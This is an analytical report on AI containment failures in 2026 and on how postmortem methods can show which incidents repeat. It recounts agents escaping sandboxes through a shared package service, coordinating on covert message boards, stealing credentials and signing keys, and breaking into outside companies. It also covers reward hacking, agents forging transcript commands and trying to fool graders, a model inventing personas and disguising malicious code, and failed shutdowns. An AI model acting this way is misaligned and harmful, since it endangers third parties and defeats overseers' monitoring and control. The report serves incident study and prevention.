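# Learning from repeated containment failures across AI model generations

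## Containment, model generations and what counts as a repeat

In AI development, containment means the technical limits on what a model can reach or change while a developer trains it, tests it or uses it internally. A containment failure occurs when a model reaches or changes something that those limits should have kept from it. Several failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, came to light in the summer of 2026, and some looked much like earlier ones.

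Strictly speaking, a failure is a repeat only if it shares a cause with an earlier one, even if the two look alike. This is harder to determine when the failures involve different model generations (a generation is a model plus the versions from the same period of training), because by then the developer has changed the model and much of what surrounds it. If the cause is the same, the first repair missed it, but an investigator who wrongly assumes a common cause may spend weeks on the wrong system.

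### Sandboxes, and tests with the safeguards off

Developers usually contain a model by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They need one because current models, when working as agents, write and run code, install software and continue for hours without anyone approving each step. The sandbox should keep errors, and any more serious misbehavior, from affecting important systems.

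A sandbox cannot be completely sealed, because an agent with no software or files can do few of the tasks worth training or testing it on. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion by its agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes how OpenAI had balanced usefulness and isolation. Each agent got a usable computer, with separate controls on the network, and a shared internal package service supplied software so that sandboxes did not need to contact the public internet. That service turned out to be the weak point. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research, notes that the service's developers had not, as far as the researchers understood, designed it to keep users apart. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate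 from one another could therefore see one another's activity.

Many of the failures happened in security tests, often capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on a practice system, and the model must break in and retrieve it. The tester usually doesn't prescribe a method, so the exercise rewards looking everywhere.

Testers commonly run these exercises with the released product's safeguards switched off. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests. If the classifiers were left on, the test would measure them instead of the model. For an alignment assessment in September 2026, Anthropic ran three incident transcripts through its released classifiers. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably because the instructions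 described an attack exercise. The classifiers would therefore have stopped these tests near the start.

Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove the model's own safety training, and Anthropic specifies in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models kept theirs. But safety then depends mostly on containment, and the model is more likely to misbehave than in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround its released product.

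A model can end up acting where it shouldn't by breaking through a barrier or because the barrier was left open. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the shared package service. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but their machines were online because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner (an outside organisation that builds or runs tests for a developer).

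The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* describes a different kind of case. AISI had deliberately granted internet access so that agents could download tools, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent used that access against real people and organisations. The agents exceeded the task's scope, but AISI states explicitly that no model escaped its sandbox. Strictly, these cases are not containment failures, because no technical limit blocked the agents' actions. Investigators should still record them, because a tendency learned in training can show up whether the barrier is sound, open or absent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued, and the same model produced the incident that worries Anthropic most among its own.

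### Rewards, impossible tasks and written reasoning

Such tendencies come largely from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes whatever preceded a high score more likely next time. Graders often check only the result, not how the model reached it, so a model can earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

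OpenAI gives an example from the training of the models involved in the intrusion. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and got full credit, so training reinforced this behavior. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface with no such function, and took administrator control of its machine to do it. This sort of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of one training run behind the model chiefly responsible for the intrusion.

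Tasks with no legitimate solution make matters worse, and they can arise by accident, as when a benchmark specifies a software flaw that no one can exploit. In the security test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an improvised message board inside the package service. Developers train agents to persist because long tasks require it, and this persistence keeps them searching after legitimate approaches have failed. Impossible tasks are not the whole explanation, because AISI found that some of its agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

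Investigators learn most of this from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which is the best evidence available but not fully reliable. In July 2026 Anthropic relied on its models' written reasoning when it reported that they had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation. By September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. It now attributes much of the behaviour to biased reasoning, its term for a model's selective reading of evidence in favour of continuing its task. The problem may grow with newer models. The news outlet Transformer reported that researchers asked several models to answer one question while writing out reasoning about something else, and only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed it. Two generations can share a habit even when their written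 reasoning differs, or produce similar reasoning for different reasons.

### What passes from one generation to the next

A failure can return in a new model through three channels: infrastructure (old machines and software), the model itself (what it carries over from earlier models) and the organisation (established ways of working).

Infrastructure is the easiest carry-over between models to see. Developers reuse sandboxes, shared services, credentials and evaluation partners, because rebuilding them for each model would be slow and would make results harder to compare. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed took place in tests from the same partner. Material left behind by earlier agents can also carry over. On 19 July, agents found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different OpenAI model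 from the one that had led the intrusion. OpenAI describes their model as distinct in its later training but from the same family as Astra, which was still to come.

Problems can pass from one model generation to the next through the models' lineage. A developer may start a new version from a checkpoint, a saved state of an earlier one, so the new version begins with whatever the old one had learned. The developer may also train a model on text that earlier models generated, or put it through the same training tasks. Many of those tasks can be faulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in the spring and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint to undo training.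 In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour.

Habits and standing decisions can also carry over between model generations. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. That decision could become unsound without any failure in the set-up. Introducing a new model also does not retrain the people who read the alerts. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a security test that was using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised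 that there was no need to stop the run.

The channels feed one another, which makes repeats hard to classify. On 8 July, after the company had rebuilt the package service, OpenAI agents built a new message board. The training of the model they ran on had overlapped with the period when the old board existed. The model may therefore have learned the behaviour from a fault in the infrastructure, and rebuilding the service would not undo that learning. The sequence doesn't prove this, since a capable agent facing the same obstacle could have come up with the idea independently. But when OpenAI reviewed past training, it found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels and that training had reinforced this, which makes a learned habit the more likely explanation.

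Much also changes between generations. Models become more capable, so a new one may easily exploit a flaw that its predecessor never found. They also become more persistent, partly by design. Their learned tendencies change less predictably. When Anthropic gave its models simulated tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted to get out in 70% of runs and the later Mythos 5 in 59%, while the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The exact figures depend on how the simulation is built, but they show that a stronger model does not necessarily behave worse. Developers also change the safeguards around their models. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints, monitoring of complete runs and an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use.

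### Four kinds of apparent repeat

When a later failure resembles an earlier one, it will usually be one of the following, or a mixture.

| Apparent repeat | Example | Why earlier repairs did not prevent it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfixed flaw met again | An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 got out in January 2026 by the same open path that a later research model found | Nobody had noticed the first failure, so there was no repair | Anthropic |
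| A variant of a fixed flaw | OpenAI rebuilt its package service on 5–6 July; from 8 July agents used a separate flaw in it | The repair closed particular routes and left the service in place | OpenAI |
| A learned tendency that reappears | Biased reasoning, severe in Claude Mythos 5, still turns up at a lower rate in Claude Opus 5 | Closing a route does not change the model | Anthropic |
| A chance resemblance | On 26 May OpenAI agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials, in work unrelated to the July intrusion | There may be no common cause to repair | OpenAI |

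A variant is a flaw closely related to a known one, such as the same mistake in another place or a way around an incomplete fix. OpenAI calls the July flaw separate and previously unknown, so the two flaws may have in common only the service and what agents used it for, not an error in the code. Someone who maintains the software might well count two unrelated bugs, while someone responsible for containment would say that one exposed service had let agents out twice.

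Attributing the resemblance to chance is even less certain, and the label is best treated as provisional. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July, but that does not show they were unconnected. The two episodes were less than seven weeks apart and involved the same outside company and the same sort of exposed credential. Even if the events were unconnected, both could come from a learned tendency to search for answers online, in which case the resemblance would not be chance.

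Repeated failures often have causes in both the infrastructure and the model. Anthropic's January incident and the later ones involved the same evaluation partner and an unintended route to the internet, which suggests an infrastructure cause. They also showed a tendency to continue acting against targets that might be real, which suggests a cause in the model. Anthropic believes that sealing the environment would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have changed that tendency.

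### What a second failure should change

A first containment failure exposes a flaw. If a second failure is a true recurrence, it is also evidence about the repair, or about the search that should have led to one. The organisation should therefore respond differently the second time, by reopening the case it had closed after the first.

OpenAI's actions in July show how much the two responses can differ. After agents compromised the package service and it went down, staff rebuilt it, revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. In a much more extensive response that began on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the security test from running, removed the package service from the research environment, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model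 and models derived from it. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, to harden its infrastructure and strengthen monitoring and alignment training.

The first response repaired a component, while the second affected the model's lineage and the company's schedule. Repetition was not the only reason for the difference. By 20 July, OpenAI had evidence that its agents had broken into another company's production systems, and harm on that scale would have justified a drastic response even to a first failure. But the warning was already available on 5 July. By then, responders had found an unauthorised account with lasting access and an administrator-level compromise, and agents had been reaching the internet through the same service since May.

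## The record of repeated failures, 2024 to 2026

These failures did not become public in the order they happened. Anthropic's first was in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after it had published three later ones. Google confirmed in September that its models had broken into three companies in May. An account based on news coverage will tend to start with OpenAI in July, when models had already been getting out for about six months.

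### September 2024 to April 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI was testing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on a capture-the-flag task whose target machine had failed to start. The model explored the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software that managed the test machines. It used that software to start a fresh copy of the target and got the flag from it. In the safety document published with the model, OpenAI called the behaviour benign because it resembled ordinary system administration, but also noted that the model had acquired more access when faced with an impossible task. The episode did no harm, but broken tasks and accessible shared services recur in the 2026 failures.

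The January case involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which cut the target off and made the exercise impossible. The model recognised this and tried to end the run with the designated command, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to reach the target, found an open path to the internet and came across a machine belonging to an unrelated third party. It took administrator control using a password stored on that machine, collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

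Neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built the test noticed the incident. Anthropic now ranks it as the least worrying of its four incidents, largely because the model kept trying to stop. It may still be the most useful of the four for investigating repeated failures, because a later model got out by the same path and a working stop command might have ended this run before any harm.

In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without authorisation. ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) describes that case and a better-known one from early April. In the April case, Claude Mythos Preview, which was still in testing, emailed Sam Bowman, who works on model safety at Anthropic, to say that it was on the internet. Anthropic had told the model to try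 to escape, so the email is evidence of what it could do but much weaker evidence of what it would do unasked. The April case is therefore a poor match for July's intrusion, though news reports list the two together.

### One partner's environments, January to July 2026

The January run used an environment built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers. Six later Anthropic runs in Irregular's environments also went wrong, and the seven runs make up the company's four incidents. All the prompts told the model that it had no internet access, and none specified which systems were in scope. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with nobody watching.

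Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and probably happened in April. Anthropic dates the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July to that month, and Opus 4.7 was the oldest model involved. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise and accidentally given it almost the same name as a real one. In all four runs, the model treated the real company's systems as part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the flag, then widened its search and came across the real company's web application. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, the model described the site as real and assumed that the exercise covered it. The attack ended when the site's systems stopped responding. The model also came across user accounts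 whose names suggested a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them.

In May, Google's Gemini models got onto the internet during an exercise run by Irregular and broke into the servers of three companies. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google confirmed this after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, and that the models reportedly retrieved no information. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google was by then one of the few large developers that had not disclosed a lapse. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026), Google stayed silent for months, but that depends on when it found out. If it first heard from Irregular at the end of July, as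 OpenAI did about its own case, it kept quiet for about seven weeks.

The Claude Mythos 5 incident happened sometime between April and late July. The model found credentials inside the exercise that worked on the real internet, and decided to publish malicious software in a public repository so that the fictional target would install it. It spent most of the run getting an account there. The repository required an email address, the email providers wanted a phone number, and the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one before it found a free provider that the repository had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. Anthropic believes that all belonged to security vendors that routinely examine new packages in isolation. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. The repository removed the package within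 an hour, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another.

Anthropic's internal research model, which the company considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, probably ran in June, since its written reasoning takes that to be the date on the systems it could see. It worked on its task as intended until the target machine reached its configured 24-hour limit and shut down automatically. While looking for the missing target, the model ended up on the public internet. After long deliberation, it concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet and that the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors. It broke into several of them. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

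In July, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious impact. By September it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because the model had explained away evidence that its targets were real. Both rankings can be right, since the first is about harm and the second is about the model, but an investigator who copies a severity rating from one document into another should check which of the two it measures.

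Two more developers had the same trouble with Irregular. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an exercise in which a fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. An OpenAI model, told that it was offline, exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used the credentials for operating it. OpenAI doesn't name the model or give the date. The name mix-up closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case, but neither company identifies the site, so it is unclear whether the two models attacked the same one.

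Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model breached a company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August and attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, Reuters reported in *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026).

These incidents came to light after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Anthropic started reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. Anthropic found the January incident in August, when it was assembling transcripts for METR and came across a set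 that its first search had missed. Irregular has since paused the OpenAI evaluations and added safeguards to the environment, and Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes Irregular telling the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that others had already disclosed. That is broadly right, because environments that should have been offline were online. But Anthropic's accounts describe several ways out. Opus 4.7 had a direct connection, Mythos 5 used credentials it had found, and the internal research model went through its target machines, which had their own internet access. Fixing only one of these would have left the others open.

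### OpenAI's package service, April to early July 2026

While models were leaving Irregular's environments unnoticed, OpenAI's agents were probing the shared package service. OpenAI's account begins with events on 8 May, but a table at the end shows that agents first wrote a file to the service on 20 April.

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents stored online, but it had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, leaving a file behind. Four days later, another agent could not get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, so it left a note on the service asking for an upload. From 13 May, other agents came across such notes and began writing their own. They could do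 this without breaking in because OpenAI had issued them all the same credentials for the service.

On 26 May agents did reach the internet through a flaw in the service, relying partly on information from the message board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions no response in its account. That evening, agents in an unrelated workload, which had limited web access by design, used leaked credentials to create a project on Hugging Face. This is the earliest confirmed case of these agents writing a file to an outside platform.

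The agents' access grew through June. By 4 June they could relay requests through the service to any outside address, and by 12 June they could reach an internal interface of the service. By 17 June agents were coordinating on a second copy of the service. On 26 June agents in a security test exploited another flaw to obtain administrator credentials and created their own administrator accounts. From then until 4 July they could install add-ons that ran their commands on the service.

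The alert on 27 June came a day after agents had taken control of the service. The monitoring tool had detected one symptom, a scan of the internal network. Responders recognised that agents were using the service as a way into the network as well as a message board, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the volume of the agents' activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July.

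The administrator-level compromise went unnoticed until the outage exposed it. During the repair of 5 and 6 July, responders kept the old service's storage as evidence, removed the shared credential from new workloads and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board or of the significance of agents communicating. One team had seen the board in May and the responders had identified it in June, but the company had failed to tell the people deciding on the repair.

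The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Later that day, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through it and failed each time, so the repair would have appeared to be working. Security tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the service came online, an agent reached a public bug-tracking website.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents set up new message boards the same day. On 9 July, two of them independently took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. The second then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent got around them through the package service. By then agents also had a leaked credential for an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and were using the account to store stolen material and tools.

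On 10 July an agent found 14 leaked Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got Hugging Face's systems to disclose some of their own credentials, and that afternoon agents began running commands on its production servers. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's package service yet again, through another unknown flaw, and stolen the key it used to sign administrator credentials.

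In an independent count for the week of 7 to 13 July, METR estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from OpenAI's internal research model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, based on METR's evidence.

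An agent with an impossible task had started the board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help, and more than 50 others joined within hours. They soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. As METR understands it, they could have submitted those flags and passed. They held back because they had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Much of what they did over the next three days, including the attack, came from their efforts to get past that supposed check.

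These efforts became surprisingly organised. A later agent, with the same task as the board's founder but a larger budget, took over much of the coordination and handed out hundreds of assignments. Recipients often passed parts of their work to other agents. Some agents ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, so that the rest could learn how the scorer behaved. Agents also developed a way to make a transcript show a command other than the one they had run. METR found that this had worked in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always as a small test. It found only rare signs that agents intended to deceive humans rather than the automated scorer.

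OpenAI says the agents attacked because they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer so that they could fool it. METR's explanation deserves more weight because it rests on a closer reading of the agents' reasoning, though some agents did look for answers. The difference matters in practice because keeping answer keys out of reach would do little to stop agents that were after the scorer.

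METR's figures have limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked mainly from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The figures leave out the boards of May and June and what happened inside OpenAI on 19 July.

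Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI did. It disclosed a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service. Agents used a publicly known flaw to take control of the machine hosting the service, moved into connected systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. In a separate run, a different internal model reused the signing key that earlier agents had stolen. OpenAI began stopping the security tests that evening.

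The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had stored outside. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads on the responsible family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. The company's list of what was running was therefore incomplete even during a deliberate shutdown. By late August, the Alabama attorney general's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the intrusion, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

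### The UK AI Security Institute's test, 25 to 28 July

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI began the evaluation in which agents misused the internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. It tested seven models on two simulated networks. Mythos 5 went beyond its remit in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

Most of the 19 catalogued actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on an alert person.

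The set-up contributed to these failures. The prompt named the networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but did not tell agents how they could use the open internet. In some runs, another error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

Agents also passed material to one another here. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. In the package service, the material had come from other OpenAI agents. Because it can also come from another company's agents, a developer that cleans up only its own systems can still encounter it.

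AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. But the alert came only on the fourth day, because the evaluation itself had no real-time monitoring. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls.

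### September to November 2026

On 20 September, after OpenAI's repairs, an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filtering and reached the internet, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

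OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) judged that the upgrades OpenAI had made after July had proved insufficient. That is true of the barrier and the shutdown, but detection had improved a great deal, from weeks of missed or misread signals to 15 minutes. Fortune, which published Kahn's article, also reported that week that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. In August, OpenAI had said that the activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion did not affect customer data.

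Another OpenAI case became public on 6 November. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that when the approved network connection of its sandbox failed, an internal research model wrote its own network code and probed the surrounding cloud services for a way to the internet. A second model tried to mislead AI graders with fake notes. The first incident looks much like the one on 8 May, when an agent that could not open its documents looked for another way online. OpenAI had already concluded in August that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when an expected tool or connection did not work.

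### All cases in order

The table places undated cases by the latest time at which they could have happened. "Irregular" marks a test in that company's environment.

| When | Model | What happened | Who noticed | What came next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Used exposed management software to get the flag | OpenAI staff | OpenAI described it in the model's safety document | OpenAI |
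| January 2026 | Early Claude Opus 4.6 checkpoint (Irregular) | Took control of a third party's machine | Nobody until Anthropic's search in August | Anthropic notified the affected party | Anthropic |
| March | Alibaba-affiliated model | Connected to an outside server and tried to mine cryptocurrency | Its developers | The case became public | *When the sandbox isn’t safe* |
| Early April | Claude Mythos Preview | Reached the internet after an instruction to escape | A researcher, from the model's email | The case became public | *When the sandbox isn’t safe* |
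| Probably April | Claude Opus 4.7, four runs (Irregular) | Attacked a real company with a name like the target's | Nobody until Anthropic's review in July | Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
| 8 May | OpenAI agent in training | Tried and failed to reach the internet | No one at the time, on OpenAI's account | Training continued | OpenAI |
| 12–26 May | OpenAI agents in training | Built a message board, then reached the internet | An internal team, around 26 May | No recorded response | OpenAI |
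| May | Google Gemini models (Irregular) | Broke into three companies | First reported by the Wall Street Journal in September | Google confirmed it | Kerns |
| Probably June | Anthropic internal research model (Irregular) | Broke into third-party systems, then stopped | Nobody until Anthropic's review in July | Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
| 26 June – 4 July | OpenAI agents in a security test | Took administrator control of the package service | Monitoring on 27 June; responders after the outage | The run continued; OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5–6 July | OpenAI |
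| 8–13 July | OpenAI internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | OpenAI blocked the test and shut down the model family | OpenAI |
| 19 July | OpenAI internal models, one of them not involved earlier | Entered OpenAI's own systems; one reused a stolen key | OpenAI's monitoring, the same day | OpenAI stopped the tests and removed the package service | OpenAI |
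| By late July | Claude Mythos 5 (Irregular) | Published malicious software and entered a vendor's database | Nobody until Anthropic's review in July | Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations | Anthropic |
| By late July | Unnamed OpenAI model (Irregular) | Exploited a real website | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Irregular paused the tests | OpenAI |
| 25–28 July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions using permitted internet access | AISI's security monitoring | AISI ended all runs within an hour | AISI |
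| By early August | Meta Muse Spark 1.1 (Irregular) | Breached a company and changed its systems | First reported by The Information | Meta confirmed it on 5 August | Mann |
| 20 September | OpenAI internal research model | Reached the internet from a restricted training environment | Monitoring, in 15 minutes | Automatic shutdown failed; OpenAI paused training | TechSpot, Forkast |
| Reported 6 November | OpenAI internal research model | Tried to reach the internet after its connection failed | First reported here from press coverage | The case became public | Kovacs |

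## Deciding whether two failures are the same, with methods from software postmortems

A list of failures in date order doesn't show which ones are related. Companies that run large online services have the same problem with outages and have developed routines for reviewing each incident, linking it to earlier ones and tracking the repairs. Much of this approach also applies to AI containment, though there is little evidence that these routines prevent repeat failures.

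### What a postmortem records

A postmortem is a written review of what happened, why, and what the organisation will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its first book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), advises teams to decide in advance which events require one. Common criteria include data loss, an outage longer than a set limit, and a problem that monitoring missed. Such a rule would probably have required a postmortem at OpenAI in late May, when a team saw an agent using the package service as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

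In Google's blameless postmortems, reviewers assume everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for reasons why that information was wrong or incomplete. This is partly practical, because people who expect punishment hide what they know. Reviewers using this approach would ask whether the on-call staff who let OpenAI's run continue on 27 June knew what the other team had seen a month earlier, and whether they had clear authority to stop a run, while reviewers looking for a culprit would stop once they had identified those staff.

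A standard template makes postmortems comparable. Google's has separate fields for the trigger, which set off the incident, and the root causes, which made it possible. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, from the same book, describes an invented 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search service. After a new sonnet is discovered, crowds of users search for a word that appears in no other Shakespeare text. Each failed search leaks a small amount of computing resources, and under heavy load the service collapses. The surge in searches is the trigger. The leak is a root cause that had been there all along, too small to notice, and another surge could expose it again. Similarly, the target machine in one of Anthropic's tests shut down after 24 hours, which triggered the model's search for another target, but the search led outside only because a path to the internet was open.

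Consistent fields also let a company tally its incidents. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of postmortems written between 2010 and 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of outages, configuration changes 31% and hardware 2%. The most common root cause was software (41.35%), followed by failures in the development process (20.23%), complex system behaviour (16.90%), deployment planning (6.74%) and network failures (2.75%). These figures are useful for deciding where to invest, since about two thirds of the outages began with a change Google had made. They are too coarse to identify a repeat, because two outages can both count as "software" and have nothing else in common.

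The postmortem should also lead to repairs. The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in Google's later workbook recommends giving every action an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a verifiable end state. It criticises a sample postmortem whose only preventive action is to make humans less error-prone. Google files the actions in its ordinary bug tracker so managers can see which remain open. *Postmortem Action Items* (2017) adds that an outage with several contributing causes needs a plan that addresses each one.

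When incidents keep repeating, Google suggests asking whether the earlier actions were too slow, whether they were the right ones, and whether people are patching over a more serious problem. It also suggests bringing together the people who worked on the postmortems of similar incidents. At OpenAI in early July, that group would have included the team that had seen the message board in May, the June responders, and the people planning the repair.

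### Linking a new incident to old ones

In a large company nobody remembers every past incident, so engineers record links between them. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (Ghosh, Grover et al., 2024) describes three labels that Microsoft uses for these links. A link is "duplicate" if both reports come from the same failure, "related" if a common fault produced different symptoms, and "responsible" if one failure led to the other.

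The distinction also helps with containment failures. The reuse on 19 July of OpenAI's stolen signing key was partly a consequence of the earlier theft, so the right label is "responsible", even though it looks like a second model repeating the first one's behaviour. The intrusions of late June and 8 July are better described as "related", because agents used different flaws in the same exposed service.

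Written descriptions often hide such links. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, a fault affecting calendar information in one product reduced the availability of a user directory in another, and the two incident titles had almost nothing in common. The researchers therefore combined the text of each incident with a map of 610 services and more than 5,500 dependencies between them. Their method scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no false or missed links, 14% higher than the best earlier methods. The score measures agreement with links that engineers had entered by hand, so it is weak evidence of how well the method finds links that all the engineers had missed.

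A dependency map for AI testing would list the evaluation partners, shared services and credentials that each environment depends on. It would have been especially useful this summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had failures in environments built by Irregular. Each company could see its own incidents, but linking them required knowing that the companies shared a supplier.

Timing is a less reliable guide to whether two failures are the same. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, studied 653 incidents from one year of a Microsoft email service. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.80% did so within 20 days. One category, caused by an invalid customer setting, occurred 11 times in 15 days. But 163 incidents (24.96%) had a kind of root cause that the engineers had not seen before, so there was no earlier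 incident to match them to.

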